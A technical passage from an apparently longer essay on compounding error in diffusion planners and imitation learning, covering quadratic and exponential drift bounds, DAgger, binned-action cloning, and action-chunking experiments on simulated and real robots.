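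Clinton and Lieck show a case of this in a failed run on the large AntMaze, where the generated plan went straight through a wall and the robot got stuck trying to follow it. Their model generates planning tokens one after another, so this mistake isn't limited to joint generation. Widely spaced plan points may make it more likely, because the wall can lie between two points that are ordinary on their own.

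Longer plans are also more likely to contain an impossible step, even when errors in one step don't affect later ones. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being impossible, 28% of 32-step plans contain at least one impossible step, and 63% of 100-step plans do. So a planner that does worse on longer plans doesn't necessarily have compounding error.

*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) attributes unreliable and infeasible plans to the randomness of diffusion sampling. Its method merges many sampled trajectories into a tree and acts on the most influential parts, which improved every diffusion planner tested.

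By 2026, researchers were also trying to correct the individual steps. One approach adds a *dynamics loss*, a training penalty for steps that violate the dynamics. Another generates short segments, stitches them together and then refines the result, because neighbouring states are most likely to be inconsistent at the joins. If a dynamics loss relies on a dynamics model learned offline, that model has also been trained on data without collisions, so the loss would not penalize the step through the wall.

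Most diffusion planners also limit compounding error by replanning. On locomotion tasks, Diffuser executes one action and then generates a new plan. Starting each new plan from a partly noised copy of the old one let it use a tenth of the denoising passes with little loss in performance on Walker2d medium-expert. As with the Trajectory Transformer, the later steps of a plan matter only through their influence on the first action, so accuracy at step 30 is unlikely to affect the score much. Maze2D is an exception because Diffuser follows the whole plan there. Action chunking, which means carrying out several planned actions between observations, raises separate questions about execution.

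### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

The one-step model in Ding and colleagues' experiment is a pair of feed-forward networks, each with four layers of 256 units, one for the mean and one for the spread of the next state. The diffusion model is a deeper convolutional network that processes whole sequences and was trained for twice as many iterations. Because the comparison changes the architecture, size, training and order of generation at once, we can't tell from its result which of them mattered. Jackson and colleagues' comparison with an ensemble of one-step models has the same weakness.

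The transformer column in their table should be a closer test, since a transformer also models sequences. With a transformer in place of the diffusion model, the same pipeline scored 44.2 with TD3+BC and 51.9 with IQL, compared with 67.9 and 64.1 for the diffusion model. Ding and colleagues had predicted that the transformer would do worse because an autoregressive model accumulates error, but their detailed results suggest that accumulated error doesn't explain most of the gap. At a horizon of one step, before errors could accumulate, the transformer averaged 29.9 with TD3+BC and 42.7 with IQL, already 17 and 10 points below the 32-step diffusion model at the same horizon. The transformer's scores rose with the horizon up to five steps and fell at seven.

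The diffusion model's target return was also tuned more than the transformer's. Ding and colleagues tried three targets per task for the diffusion model, all between 0.4 and 1.0 on their scale, and chose the best. They gave the transformer one target per robot, between 5.0 and 9.1. If the transformer trained on the same return labels as the diffusion model, its targets were many times larger than any return in its data. If it trained on undiscounted returns, as the Decision Transformer does, the larger targets may be reasonable.

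Ding and colleagues came close to running the right control. They built an autoregressive diffusion model of the same size, which generates one step at a time, and measured its speed. Sampling a batch of seven-step futures took 0.198 seconds, compared with 0.031 for the joint model. Generating the imagined data for one policy would have taken about 27.5 hours instead of four, so they never trained policies with it. The experiment therefore doesn't show which model gives better policies.

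In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models, found a strong configuration and then changed one component at a time. All of the planners generate the steps of a plan jointly, so the study doesn't test whether joint generation beats autoregressive generation. It does show how much scores can vary when the generation order stays the same.

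The clearest example comes from Adroit, the simulated robot hand. Lu and colleagues compared two networks for removing noise, a transformer and the convolutional U-Net that most earlier diffusion planners use, and averaged each network's scores over eight datasets.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 2.6 | 69.5 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 1.5 | 23.3 |
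| U-Net | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| U-Net | 15.8 | −0.6 |
| U-Net | 63.1 | 67.8 |

Switching to a U-Net lowered the score from nearly 70 to zero, with the same data and the same way of generating plans. The U-Net needed about 24 times as many parameters to catch up. Someone comparing a diffusion planner with a small one-step model could easily mistake a similar difference between networks for a benefit of avoiding compounding error.

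Their best planner, Diffusion Veteran, also differs from Diffuser in generating only states, usually several environment steps apart. A separate *inverse dynamics* network predicts which action leads towards the next planned state. Diffusion Veteran samples 50 plans and uses a value network to pick one, whereas Diffuser uses gradients to steer the denoising towards high return. Picking from 50 plans averaged 69.5 on the hand, compared with 62.0 for gradient steering. A single plan with no selection or steering averaged 60.9, so most of the score came from imitating the logs.

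Together these choices matter a great deal in the mazes. Over four AntMaze datasets, Diffusion Veteran averaged 83.2 and Diffuser 13.3, although both generate whole plans at once. On the two datasets from the largest maze, Diffuser scored 27.3 and 17.3, while the Trajectory Transformer, guided by a Q-function, scored at least 60.0 on both, even though it generates every token in order. These numbers come from different papers, so small gaps between them would not be meaningful, but joint generation was clearly not enough for success in a large maze, and the Trajectory Transformer did better without it.

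Lu and colleagues also compared planners with *diffusion policies*, which use the same denoising method to choose only the current action, without predicting the future. On locomotion, a diffusion policy beat every planner. In the mazes and in a kitchen task for a robot arm, Diffusion Veteran came first, with a wide lead in the kitchen (83.8 against 66.6) and a narrow one in AntMaze (83.2 against 80.5). Locomotion, where Ding and colleagues measured their 44%, is therefore a poor test of the benefits of accurate long plans.

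Diffusion Forcing makes the missing experiment possible in principle, because one trained network can generate a plan step by step or all at once. A researcher could run both orders with the same weights, data and value estimates, so any difference in the plans would come from the order and the noise schedule. The test would need a task where the far end of the plan matters, and it should measure the rule-breaking $\delta_k$ of each step as well as the final score. It would not show whether a network that learns every mixture of noise levels is worse at each of them than a network trained for one.

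## Drift during execution: what imitation theory proves

A robot has to carry out any plan in the real environment, where its own actions can take it away from the logged data. Most of the theory about this drift comes from *imitation learning*, the study of policies that learn by copying a demonstrator, called the expert. In offline control, the demonstrator is the behaviour policy, whether or not it performs well. The results apply most directly to behaviour cloning and to the Trajectory Transformer's unmodified beam search, which imitates the logs. They apply less to planners that search for reward, because those planners depart from the demonstrator on purpose.

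### A loss that grows with the square of the horizon

Suppose that an expert always takes the same action in the same state, that a task lasts $H$ steps, and that each step pays between 0 and 1. Train a policy $\hat\pi$ on the expert's trajectories, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that its action differs from the expert's in the state the expert has reached at step $t$. The average of these chances, $\epsilon$, is a one-step error, because every input comes from the expert's own trajectory. It limits the loss of reward during execution as follows:

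1. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so it passes through the expert's states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. After the mistake, it may be in a state that the data never covered, where its training doesn't constrain its actions. At worst it earns nothing from step $t$ onwards and loses $H-t+1$ points.
3. Adding up the possible steps for the first mistake gives

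$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\ \le\ H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\ =\ H^2\epsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved this quadratic bound. One factor of $H$ appears because a longer task gives more chances to slip, and the other because each slip can spoil more steps.

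The table describes a policy that makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise earns one point per step. In one case a mistake ends all further reward, and in the other the policy loses 10 steps of reward and then continues as before.

| Steps in the task | Expected loss, no recovery | Expected loss, 10-step recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 99 |

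Without recovery, going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the loss by about 75, close to the hundredfold increase that quadratic growth would give. After that the growth slows, because by 10,000 steps a slip is nearly certain and most of the reward is already lost. With recovery, the loss stays near 1% of the reward at any length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth really happens on some problems. They cite a predictor that errs with probability $\epsilon$ when its previous input is correct. When it runs on its own output, its expected number of mistakes is

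$$\frac H2-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12 .$$

Errors build up this way in a string of zeros and ones where each symbol should repeat the one before, since a mistake flips every later symbol until another mistake flips them back. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 symbols, a teacher-forced test would average one mistake, while a free run would average about 284 wrong symbols.

### Recoverability, and what DAgger changes

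The two loss columns differ in how much a single mistake can cost. Let the learner take one wrong action and then hand control to the expert. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the most reward that this can lose:

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)\le u\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ the learner reaches.}$$

A task is *recoverable* if $u$ stays small no matter how long the task is. When a hopper leans slightly too far, a good controller can right it and lose only a little speed. But if one bad torque could push the hopper past the permitted tilt, $u$ would be as large as the number of steps left.

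With this constant, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le u\,H\,\epsilon_{\text{own}} .$$

The proof compares a series of mixed policies that run the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert afterwards. Raising $t$ by one lets the learner choose one more action, which lowers expected performance by at most $u$ times the chance that the action is wrong. There are $H$ such changes between the pure expert and the pure learner. In the table's second case, $u$ is 10, so the bound on the total drop is $10\times1{,}000\times0.001=10$.

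Cloning keeps the error rate low only in the expert's states, so $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$, the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, can still be high. A small $u$ means that the expert could recover, but the learner may never have seen a recovery. A hopper policy trained on flawless hops could choose the wrong torque at every step once it leans too far, and fall from a position from which the expert would have recovered.

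Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) aims to lower $\epsilon_{\text{own}}$ directly by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Each round adds these labels to the dataset and retrains on all of it, and the final choice is the policy that does best in validation. After roughly $uH$ rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one of the policies loses at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen kind could have achieved over the states from all the rounds. This bound is linear in $H$ if $u$ doesn't grow with the horizon, but no better than cloning's if $u$ is about as large as $H$.

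Although DAgger can't be run offline, some logs contain part of the data it would collect. The medium-replay hopper data, for example, include stumbles by a controller that was still learning. But after a stumble, the logs record the action that controller took, whereas DAgger would record the action the expert would have taken.

### When longer tasks need no extra demonstrations

The quadratic bound takes $\epsilon$ as given, but in practice $\epsilon$ depends on the amount of data, and longer demonstrations contain more data. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate a theorem, which they credit to Dylan Foster and colleagues (2024), that removes the horizon from the bound under certain conditions.

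The theorem concerns the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the logged action. Sequence models minimise the same loss. Because the dynamics are the same for every policy, the policy with the lowest total log loss also gives the logged trajectories, taken whole, the highest probability. Each trajectory then counts as a single sample from a distribution over trajectories, whatever its length.

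Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner chooses from, and suppose that it is finite and contains the expert. With $n$ logged trajectories and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2\big(p_{\hat\pi},p_{\pi^*}\big)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},\qquad D^2(p,q)=\int\big(\sqrt p-\sqrt q\,\big)^2 .$$

Here $p_{\hat\pi}$ and $p_{\pi^*}$ are the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions, and $D$ is the Hellinger distance between them. If returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner's expected return is at most $D$ below the expert's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.01$, this gap is at most about 6% of the highest possible return, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

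This agrees with the quadratic bound. If the model uses the same weights at every time step, all $nH$ logged actions in the $n$ trajectories help to train them. For a deterministic expert, the average error then falls roughly as $\ln|\Pi|/(nH)$. Substituting this for $\epsilon$ in $H^2\epsilon$ gives $H\ln|\Pi|/n$, and dividing by the largest possible return, $H$, leaves $\ln|\Pi|/n$. For a stochastic expert, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives a rescaled loss that falls more slowly with data, as $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, but still doesn't depend on $H$.

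The bound avoids depending on the horizon only if the learner shares weights across time. If it fitted a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $H$. Foster and colleagues also tested longer horizons with a fixed number of demonstrations. As the horizon grew, the loss relative to the expert didn't grow on Walker2d and shrank slightly on an Atari game.

The other essential condition is that $\Pi$ contains the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where it doesn't. Some policy in the set has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, yet minimising the log loss picks one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant ceiling. At $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the squared distance could reach that ceiling in a 1,000-step task. They also prove that this factor of $H$ is unavoidable for any method that adds up a separate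 loss for each step. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but its optimisation problem is impractical to solve. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they show that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth for a simple family of autoregressive models.

Waypoint-tracking controllers generated D4RL's maze data, and their actions depend on more than the current state. When a policy that sees only the current state imitates them, its error can grow with the horizon, even with unlimited data. A sequence model that also reads past steps can imitate them more closely, which is a reason to use one even if it never generates imagined rollouts.

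### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that drift during execution can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, even if the system is stable. One would expect only mild drift from the log-loss theorem.

They use a strong definition of stability. Take two copies of a system, with different starting states and different actions. The system is stable if, for some $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$,

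$$\lVert s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert .$$

Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the effect of any past disturbance dies away exponentially, both in the system alone and in the system with the expert in control. They also assume that the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic.

Even so, there are families of such problems in which a learner can reach an error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states, while every algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic policy suffers, on at least one member of the family, an execution error of at least a constant times

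$$\min\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed cap}\}.$$

The cap is lower when the policy is allowed to be steeper or more curved. At $H = 200$ steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000. In the easier cases covered by the theorem, $\epsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, so keeping the bound at step 200 as low as at the start would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. Adding the same random noise to the policy in every state doesn't help.

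The result holds for any method of using the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. It depends only on the kind of policy the method produces.

### Two systems that look the same in the data

The proof relies on two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. The state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the action has two parts, $u$ and $v$. With one choice of numbers, the systems are

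$$\text{A:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\quad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v$$
$$\text{B:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\quad y'=0.2y+v$$

where a prime marks the next step. Left alone, both settle to zero. Each has its own expert, and either expert brings $x$ to zero in one step while $y$ shrinks by a factor of five.

Suppose these demonstrations all start with $x=0$. In both systems, $y$ would disturb $x$, so both experts apply $u=-0.6y$ to cancel it, and $v=0$. Since $x$ never leaves zero, the recorded trajectories are identical. They contain no information about how $x$ behaves when it is not zero, or how the expert would respond.

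A smooth learner that copies the demonstrations must, close to rest, choose something like $u=ax-0.6y$ for some number $a$. The $y$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{A:}\ \ x'=(1.4+a)\,x,\qquad\qquad \text{B:}\ \ x'=(-0.9+a)\,x .$$

For $x$ to shrink, the multiplier has to lie between −1 and 1. The two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so they can't both lie in that range. Setting $a=-0.25$ keeps the larger one as small as possible in absolute value, with multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15. A deviation of 0.001 in $x$ then grows to about 1 after 50 steps.

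The initial deviation comes from another part of the construction. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region where the expert's first action follows a complicated function. The learner gets this function slightly wrong, and the error pushes $x$ away from zero.

Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but the learner would immediately lose reward because it would not cancel $y$ as the expert does. Imitating the expert on $y$, however, can destabilize system A. On its own, A is stable only because $x$ and $y$ counteract each other, and the copied action removes half of that interaction. The relevant stretching factor is therefore that of the real system and the learner together, which can exceed 1 even when the system is stable both alone and with the expert.

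Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this type. As training went on, the cloned policy's validation loss fell while its execution cost rose. Random actions produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system corrects itself unless the controller interferes systematically. Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss on logged data, the usual offline method, would have favoured the policies that did worse.

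### Which policies and data escape

The lower bound covers policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have the same randomness in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show how dropping any one of these restrictions can defeat the construction. Their example is the one-variable system $x'=\pm1.1x+u$, where the sign is unknown. The action that brings $x$ to zero under one sign multiplies $|x|$ by 2.2 under the other.

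- A policy with memory can try one action, see whether $x$ grew, and switch. The error grows at most once before it disappears.
- A policy can choose between the two actions at random at each step. After 10 steps, the chance that $x$ is still not zero is about one in a thousand, although in that case the error has grown more than 2,600-fold.
- A policy can choose its action by the size of $x$, alternating between narrow bands. A wrong choice pushes $x$ into a band where the policy makes the opposite choice, so the error grows at most about fivefold. Such a policy changes abruptly, and more and more often as $x$ approaches zero.

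Making a policy random does not generally prevent compounding error. For a broad class of random policies whose average action is smooth, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound, under which execution error still shrinks more slowly with data than training error does.

Collecting better data is a more practical solution. If the demonstrator's states spread over a region with a smoothly varying density, the error bound for ordinary behaviour cloning grows in proportion to $H$ rather than exponentially. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, provided that the expert stabilises it. In the example, a demonstrator who occasionally let $x$ wander would have shown how to bring it back. Slightly noisy demonstrations can therefore be more useful than flawless ones.

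If the system may be unstable without control and the data are not spread out, there is a family of problems for which every algorithm has an execution error of at least a constant times $\min\{2^H\epsilon_n,1\}$ on at least one problem. This holds whether the algorithm's policy is smooth, random or has a memory. However, for a task of 1,000 steps, the proof requires a state with at least 61 variables, and the hopper has 11. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a hopper policy must fail, although a hopper does topple without control.

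### Why the two results don't conflict

The horizon-free theorem and the exponential lower bound use different definitions of a mistake. The horizon-free theorem depends on the learner matching the expert's action exactly almost every time. This is feasible when the actions are chess moves or letters, but impossible when the expert's torque is a real number such as 0.4127, because a learned torque of 0.4126 also counts as a mistake.

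In an example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner sees $n$ exact values of an unknown function whose output never changes by more than its input does. It can estimate the function everywhere to within about $1/n$, but the chance that its estimate is exactly right at a new point is zero. If every inexact match counts as an error, its error rate is 100% however much data it has, so the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues are true but uninformative. Even the small distance between its estimate and the true value can grow in a continuous system.

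The Walker2d experiment is consistent with the lower bound. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error grows exponentially in some stable systems, and the walker and dataset tested need not be such a case.

### Where token-based sequence models fall

A model such as the Trajectory Transformer uses the log loss over a finite set of bins, but its actions drive a continuous system. Binning makes exact matches possible, so the log-loss theorem can apply to the choice of bin. The theorem doesn't cover the rounding error that execution adds. With 100 uniform bins, each torque can be off by up to 0.01 at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues note that such discretisation error can compound exponentially.

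Cao and Xie prove that, under two conditions, cloning with binned actions and log loss needs no more data than the known lower bounds, and the error from binning grows only polynomially with the horizon.

The system has to be stable, in nearly the same sense as above. If three torques are each off by at most 0.01, the action error is at most 0.017. If the effect of an error fades by 10% per step and $C=1$, the state stays within 0.17 of where the exact torques would have taken it. If the effect fades by only 1% per step, the limit is 1.7.

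The policy must also give each bin almost the same probability in nearby states. A small displacement then rarely changes the chosen bin, and each change acts like a slip in the quadratic bound. A deterministic policy breaks this condition at the edge between two bins, where a tiny change of state moves all the probability from one bin to the next. Cao and Xie also use a looser version that ignores small changes in the action, such as a move to a neighbouring bin. They show that errors can still compound exponentially when the action is smooth only in the ordinary sense.

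Turning actions into tokens with plain bins limits the rounding error for every action, but a learned code may have a small average error on the logged actions and still break the smoothness condition, which can lead to a large loss of reward. Cao and Xie's analysis covers codes for single actions. It doesn't apply directly to planners such as TAP, whose codes stand for several steps, but it is a reason to check how those codes behave away from the data.

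Token models also fall outside the class of simple policies in the exponential lower bound. They can read several past steps, jump between bins, and be more random in some states than in others. These properties let policies escape the lower-bound construction, but a trained model will not necessarily use them to correct its errors. The random policy in the one-variable example works because it alternates between two specific opposite actions, and the log loss does not reward that when the expert always chose one action.

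Neither guarantee applies to the hopper. It topples without control, so it doesn't meet Cao and Xie's stability condition, and its state is too small for the lower bound on unstable systems. According to the theory, the quantities to measure are the size of the rounding error, the spread of the logged states, and how strongly the robot and the learned policy together amplify a small disturbance.

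### The argument that per-token errors multiply

A popular argument holds that such errors doom every model that generates token by token. Yann LeCun, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, puts the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct at $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the chance that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. At $e=0.001$, the chance of success halves about every 700 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that $e$ is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens carry most of the risk, though they base this on a synthesis of other studies and haven't fitted it to data. *Limits of Reliability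 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) supports the pessimistic view with a formal account of declining quality, which assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. LeCun's formula corresponds to the no-recovery column of the table above, with the added assumption that the chance of a slip stays the same however long the training sequences are. The log-loss theorem contradicts this added assumption for a model that can represent the true distribution, since such a model needs no more training sequences to match longer ones. Real language models can't represent it exactly, so Rohatgi and colleagues' result leaves room for errors that grow with length, but it doesn't imply exponential collapse. The no-recovery assumption suits a fallen hopper much better than a model that can notice and correct mistakes in its own text.

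## Replanning, action chunking and what experiments blame for failure

After predicting fifteen actions, a robot can execute only the first, then observe the new state and predict again. Action chunking means executing several of the predicted actions, such as the first eight, before observing again. The number of actions executed between observations is the *execution horizon*.

Replanning after every action replaces an outdated plan with one based on the true state. This matters most for unstable systems. If a one-metre pole balanced on its end is nudged, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.4 when it goes unseen for a tenth of a second and 4.7 when it goes unseen for half a second. But replanning more often also gives an imperfect policy more chances to enlarge a small deviation, as in the two-variable systems of Simchowitz and colleagues.

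Some imitation learners for robot arms execute actions for as long as a second without using new observations. Their success rate is usually lowest at very short execution horizons, peaks at intermediate ones and falls again at long ones. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* notes that this is unusual, because in most other kinds of robot control the best policies replan as fast as they can.

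### Chunks in a system that settles by itself

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that chunking can prevent exponential drift if the robot is stable without feedback from the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues use the same stability condition, under which the effect of a disturbance after $t$ steps is at most $C\rho^t$ times its size, with $\rho<1$. This condition alone doesn't rule out exponential drift when the policy observes the state at every step.

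A one-variable example shows how chunks help. The real system is $x'=0.9x+u$, which settles to zero when $u=0$. The learned model is wrongly $x'=-0.9x+u$, and the learned rule is $u=0.25x$. Under the learned model, this rule shrinks $x$ to 65% of its size at every step. In the real system it gives $x'=1.15x$, so a deviation grows by 15% at every step.

Suppose the learner now plans a chunk of actions. It observes $x$ once, uses its wrong model to predict the next few steps, and chooses an action for each. The planned actions shrink quickly because the predicted $x$ does. The real system settles while the robot carries out these actions.

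| Execution horizon | Deviation after one chunk, starting from 1 | Deviation after 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 820 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.015 |

The learner's model is equally wrong in every row. The general theorem doesn't require an accurate model either. It requires that the real system settle by itself, that the policy settle its own imagined system, and that the policy's action change by at most $L_\pi$ times as much as the state does. If the execution horizon $\ell$ then satisfies

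$$\ell>\frac{\log\big(\text{a polynomial in }L_\pi\text{ and }C\big)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

the real system under the chunked policy is stable too. Its trajectory error is at most a constant times its error on the expert's own trajectories, however long the task lasts.

The paper describes the necessary chunks as short because their length grows only with the logarithm of a polynomial. Their length also depends on how fast the system settles. With $\rho=0.9$, a polynomial ten times as large adds about 22 steps to the chunk, and with $\rho=0.5$ it adds about three. The length requirement applies to the actions the robot carries out, so predicting a long chunk and replanning after its first action gives no protection.

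The paper tests this on a system with six state variables, designed to be as hard as the lower bounds allow. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions were trained on 100 demonstrations of 64 steps each, and all reached a training error of at most one in a million. The policies with short chunks, which observed the state more often, still drifted exponentially, while longer chunks reduced the drift.

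A second test used Tool Hang, a difficult task for a simulated robot arm. The demonstrator was itself a trained policy, which saw the full state and always chose the same action in the same state. The researchers used 100 of its runs to train policies that predict between 4 and 32 actions. They tested each policy at many execution horizons (the number of actions carried out before replanning), with three training runs per setting and 50 test episodes per run. Slightly longer execution horizons raised success sharply, but beyond a certain point success fell again, as the arm acted for up to a second and a half without a new observation. The number of actions predicted mattered less than the number carried out.

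The arm received target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved it towards them. That controller makes the arm settle by itself, as the theorem requires. On HalfCheetah, the policy controls the joints directly, without such a controller, and chunking severely hurt performance.

### Noise while the expert demonstrates

For systems that don't settle by themselves, the same paper changes the demonstrations. The expert gives some of them as usual. In the rest, the machine adds random noise to each action before carrying it out, and the log keeps the action that the expert intended:

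$$s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\;\pi^*(s_t)+\sigma z_t\big),\qquad \text{logged action}=\pi^*(s_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is a random vector of length at most 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The logs then contain examples of the expert recovering from small disturbances. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection.

If the expert keeps the system stable, the dynamics and the policies are smooth, and half of the demonstrations are noisy, the learner's trajectory error is at most proportional to $H/\sigma^2$ times its error on the demonstrations. Both errors are sums of squares over $H$ steps, and the bound grows linearly in $H$ instead of exponentially.

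Plain random noise is enough because it affects the state through the robot's actions, just as a policy's mistakes do. It pushes the robot furthest in the directions where the policy's mistakes would push it furthest, so those directions get the most corrective data.

The clean demonstrations are necessary too. If an expert brings a state with many variables to exactly zero and keeps it there, adding noise almost always leaves the state some distance from zero. A policy could then match every noisy demonstration and still act wrongly at zero.

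In 300-step tests on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, half of the demonstrations were noisy. On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as five rounds of DAgger, and strong noise worked best. At $\sigma=1$, the noise moved each of the six action components by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy still improved when the log contained the intended actions, but it failed badly when the log contained the noisy ones.

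Adding noise while collecting demonstrations is of limited use for offline control, because nobody can add noise to demonstrations that already exist, and ordinary logs record the action the robot carried out, including any noise.

### What the demonstrator remembers

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, from August 2026, gives a different reason for the success of chunks. Human demonstrators are not *Markovian*, meaning they don't choose each action from the current state alone. For example, someone showing a robot how to pick up a table leg may pause to check the grip, and the current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted.

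If the demonstrator always pauses for ten steps, a policy that sees only the last two images cannot tell how long it has paused. The best it can do is move on with a probability of one in ten at each step. Its pauses then last ten steps on average, but about 4% last more than 30. In the experiments the problem was worse than chance alone would produce, because a policy that repeated a cycle once tended to repeat it many times. An action chunk that starts just before the pause and covers all of it avoids the problem.

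The paper compares demonstrators on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg into a table top, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, fitting a gear onto a shaft, and doing kitchen chores. Every policy received two images from each camera, predicted 15 actions, and executed 1 to 15 of them. Each training set had at least 200 demonstrations.

With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate execution horizon on all four tasks. With Markovian demonstrators (scripts or a trained policy), a one-step horizon worked best on all four, and success fell almost steadily as the horizon grew.

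A person and a script differ in more than memory, so the most informative comparison is between two scripts on the table-leg task. The researchers gave the Markovian script hidden target offsets, waits of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg, and the peak at an intermediate horizon came back. The kitchen comparison is harder to interpret because only the policies trained on the script received an ordered list of the chores.

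### Two attempts to reduce compounding error

If long chunks work mainly by limiting compounding error, other ways of limiting it should make long chunks less necessary. The paper tested this prediction on the table-leg task.

The first intervention was to add data. With only 100 demonstrations from the Markovian script, the best execution horizon was 4, so drift did matter. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 tilted the curve only slightly further towards short horizons.

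The second was a variant of DAgger, with policies first trained on 200 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, a person marked the moment when each failed run went wrong, the script took over from there, and 40 of these corrections joined the training data. The researchers repeated this separately for five execution horizons and both scripts, marking 1,500 failures by hand. The curve shifted slightly towards short horizons for the Markovian script. It didn't noticeably move for the script with memory, whose corrections contained the same unexplained pauses as its demonstrations.

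These tests show what determines the best execution horizon, which is a narrower question than what makes policies fail. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failed attempts at screwing, some of which may well have come from compounding error. If the corrections helped about equally at every horizon, success would rise across all of them without changing which horizon is best.

The researchers also added noise to the demonstrations, which raised success at some settings but didn't clearly move the peak. They don't treat this as a clean test, because noise also makes it harder to predict what a demonstrator with memory will do next.

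The Tool Hang result remains a problem for the memory explanation, since its demonstrator was Markovian and chunks still helped. The paper suggests that this may be because the training sets were small, or because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time and discarding its failures made the remaining data depend on history. The second reason is doubtful because, if the demonstrator always chose the same action in the same state, discarding runs changes which states appear in the data but not the action taken in each. Small training sets are the better explanation, since Tool Hang used 50 or 100 demonstrations and the table-leg task also favoured chunks at 100.

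### More memory instead of longer chunks

A policy given more past frames can infer how long a pause has lasted and still take a new observation after every action. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best execution horizon was 6 for policies given two frames and 1 or 2 for policies given 16 or 20.

Policies with long memory need more data because they have many more possible inputs. With 200 demonstrations from the script with memory, the long-context policies still did poorly at execution horizons below 4. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best of them reached 93.2% while replanning at least every three steps, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which replanned every six. Each figure comes from 500 test episodes, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. This result shows that frequent replanning can match long chunks, but it is weak evidence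 that frequent replanning does better.

The difference was larger on a real two-armed robot, though with only 20 trials per setting. The two tasks were tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small plastic bag.

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions per look | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
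| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

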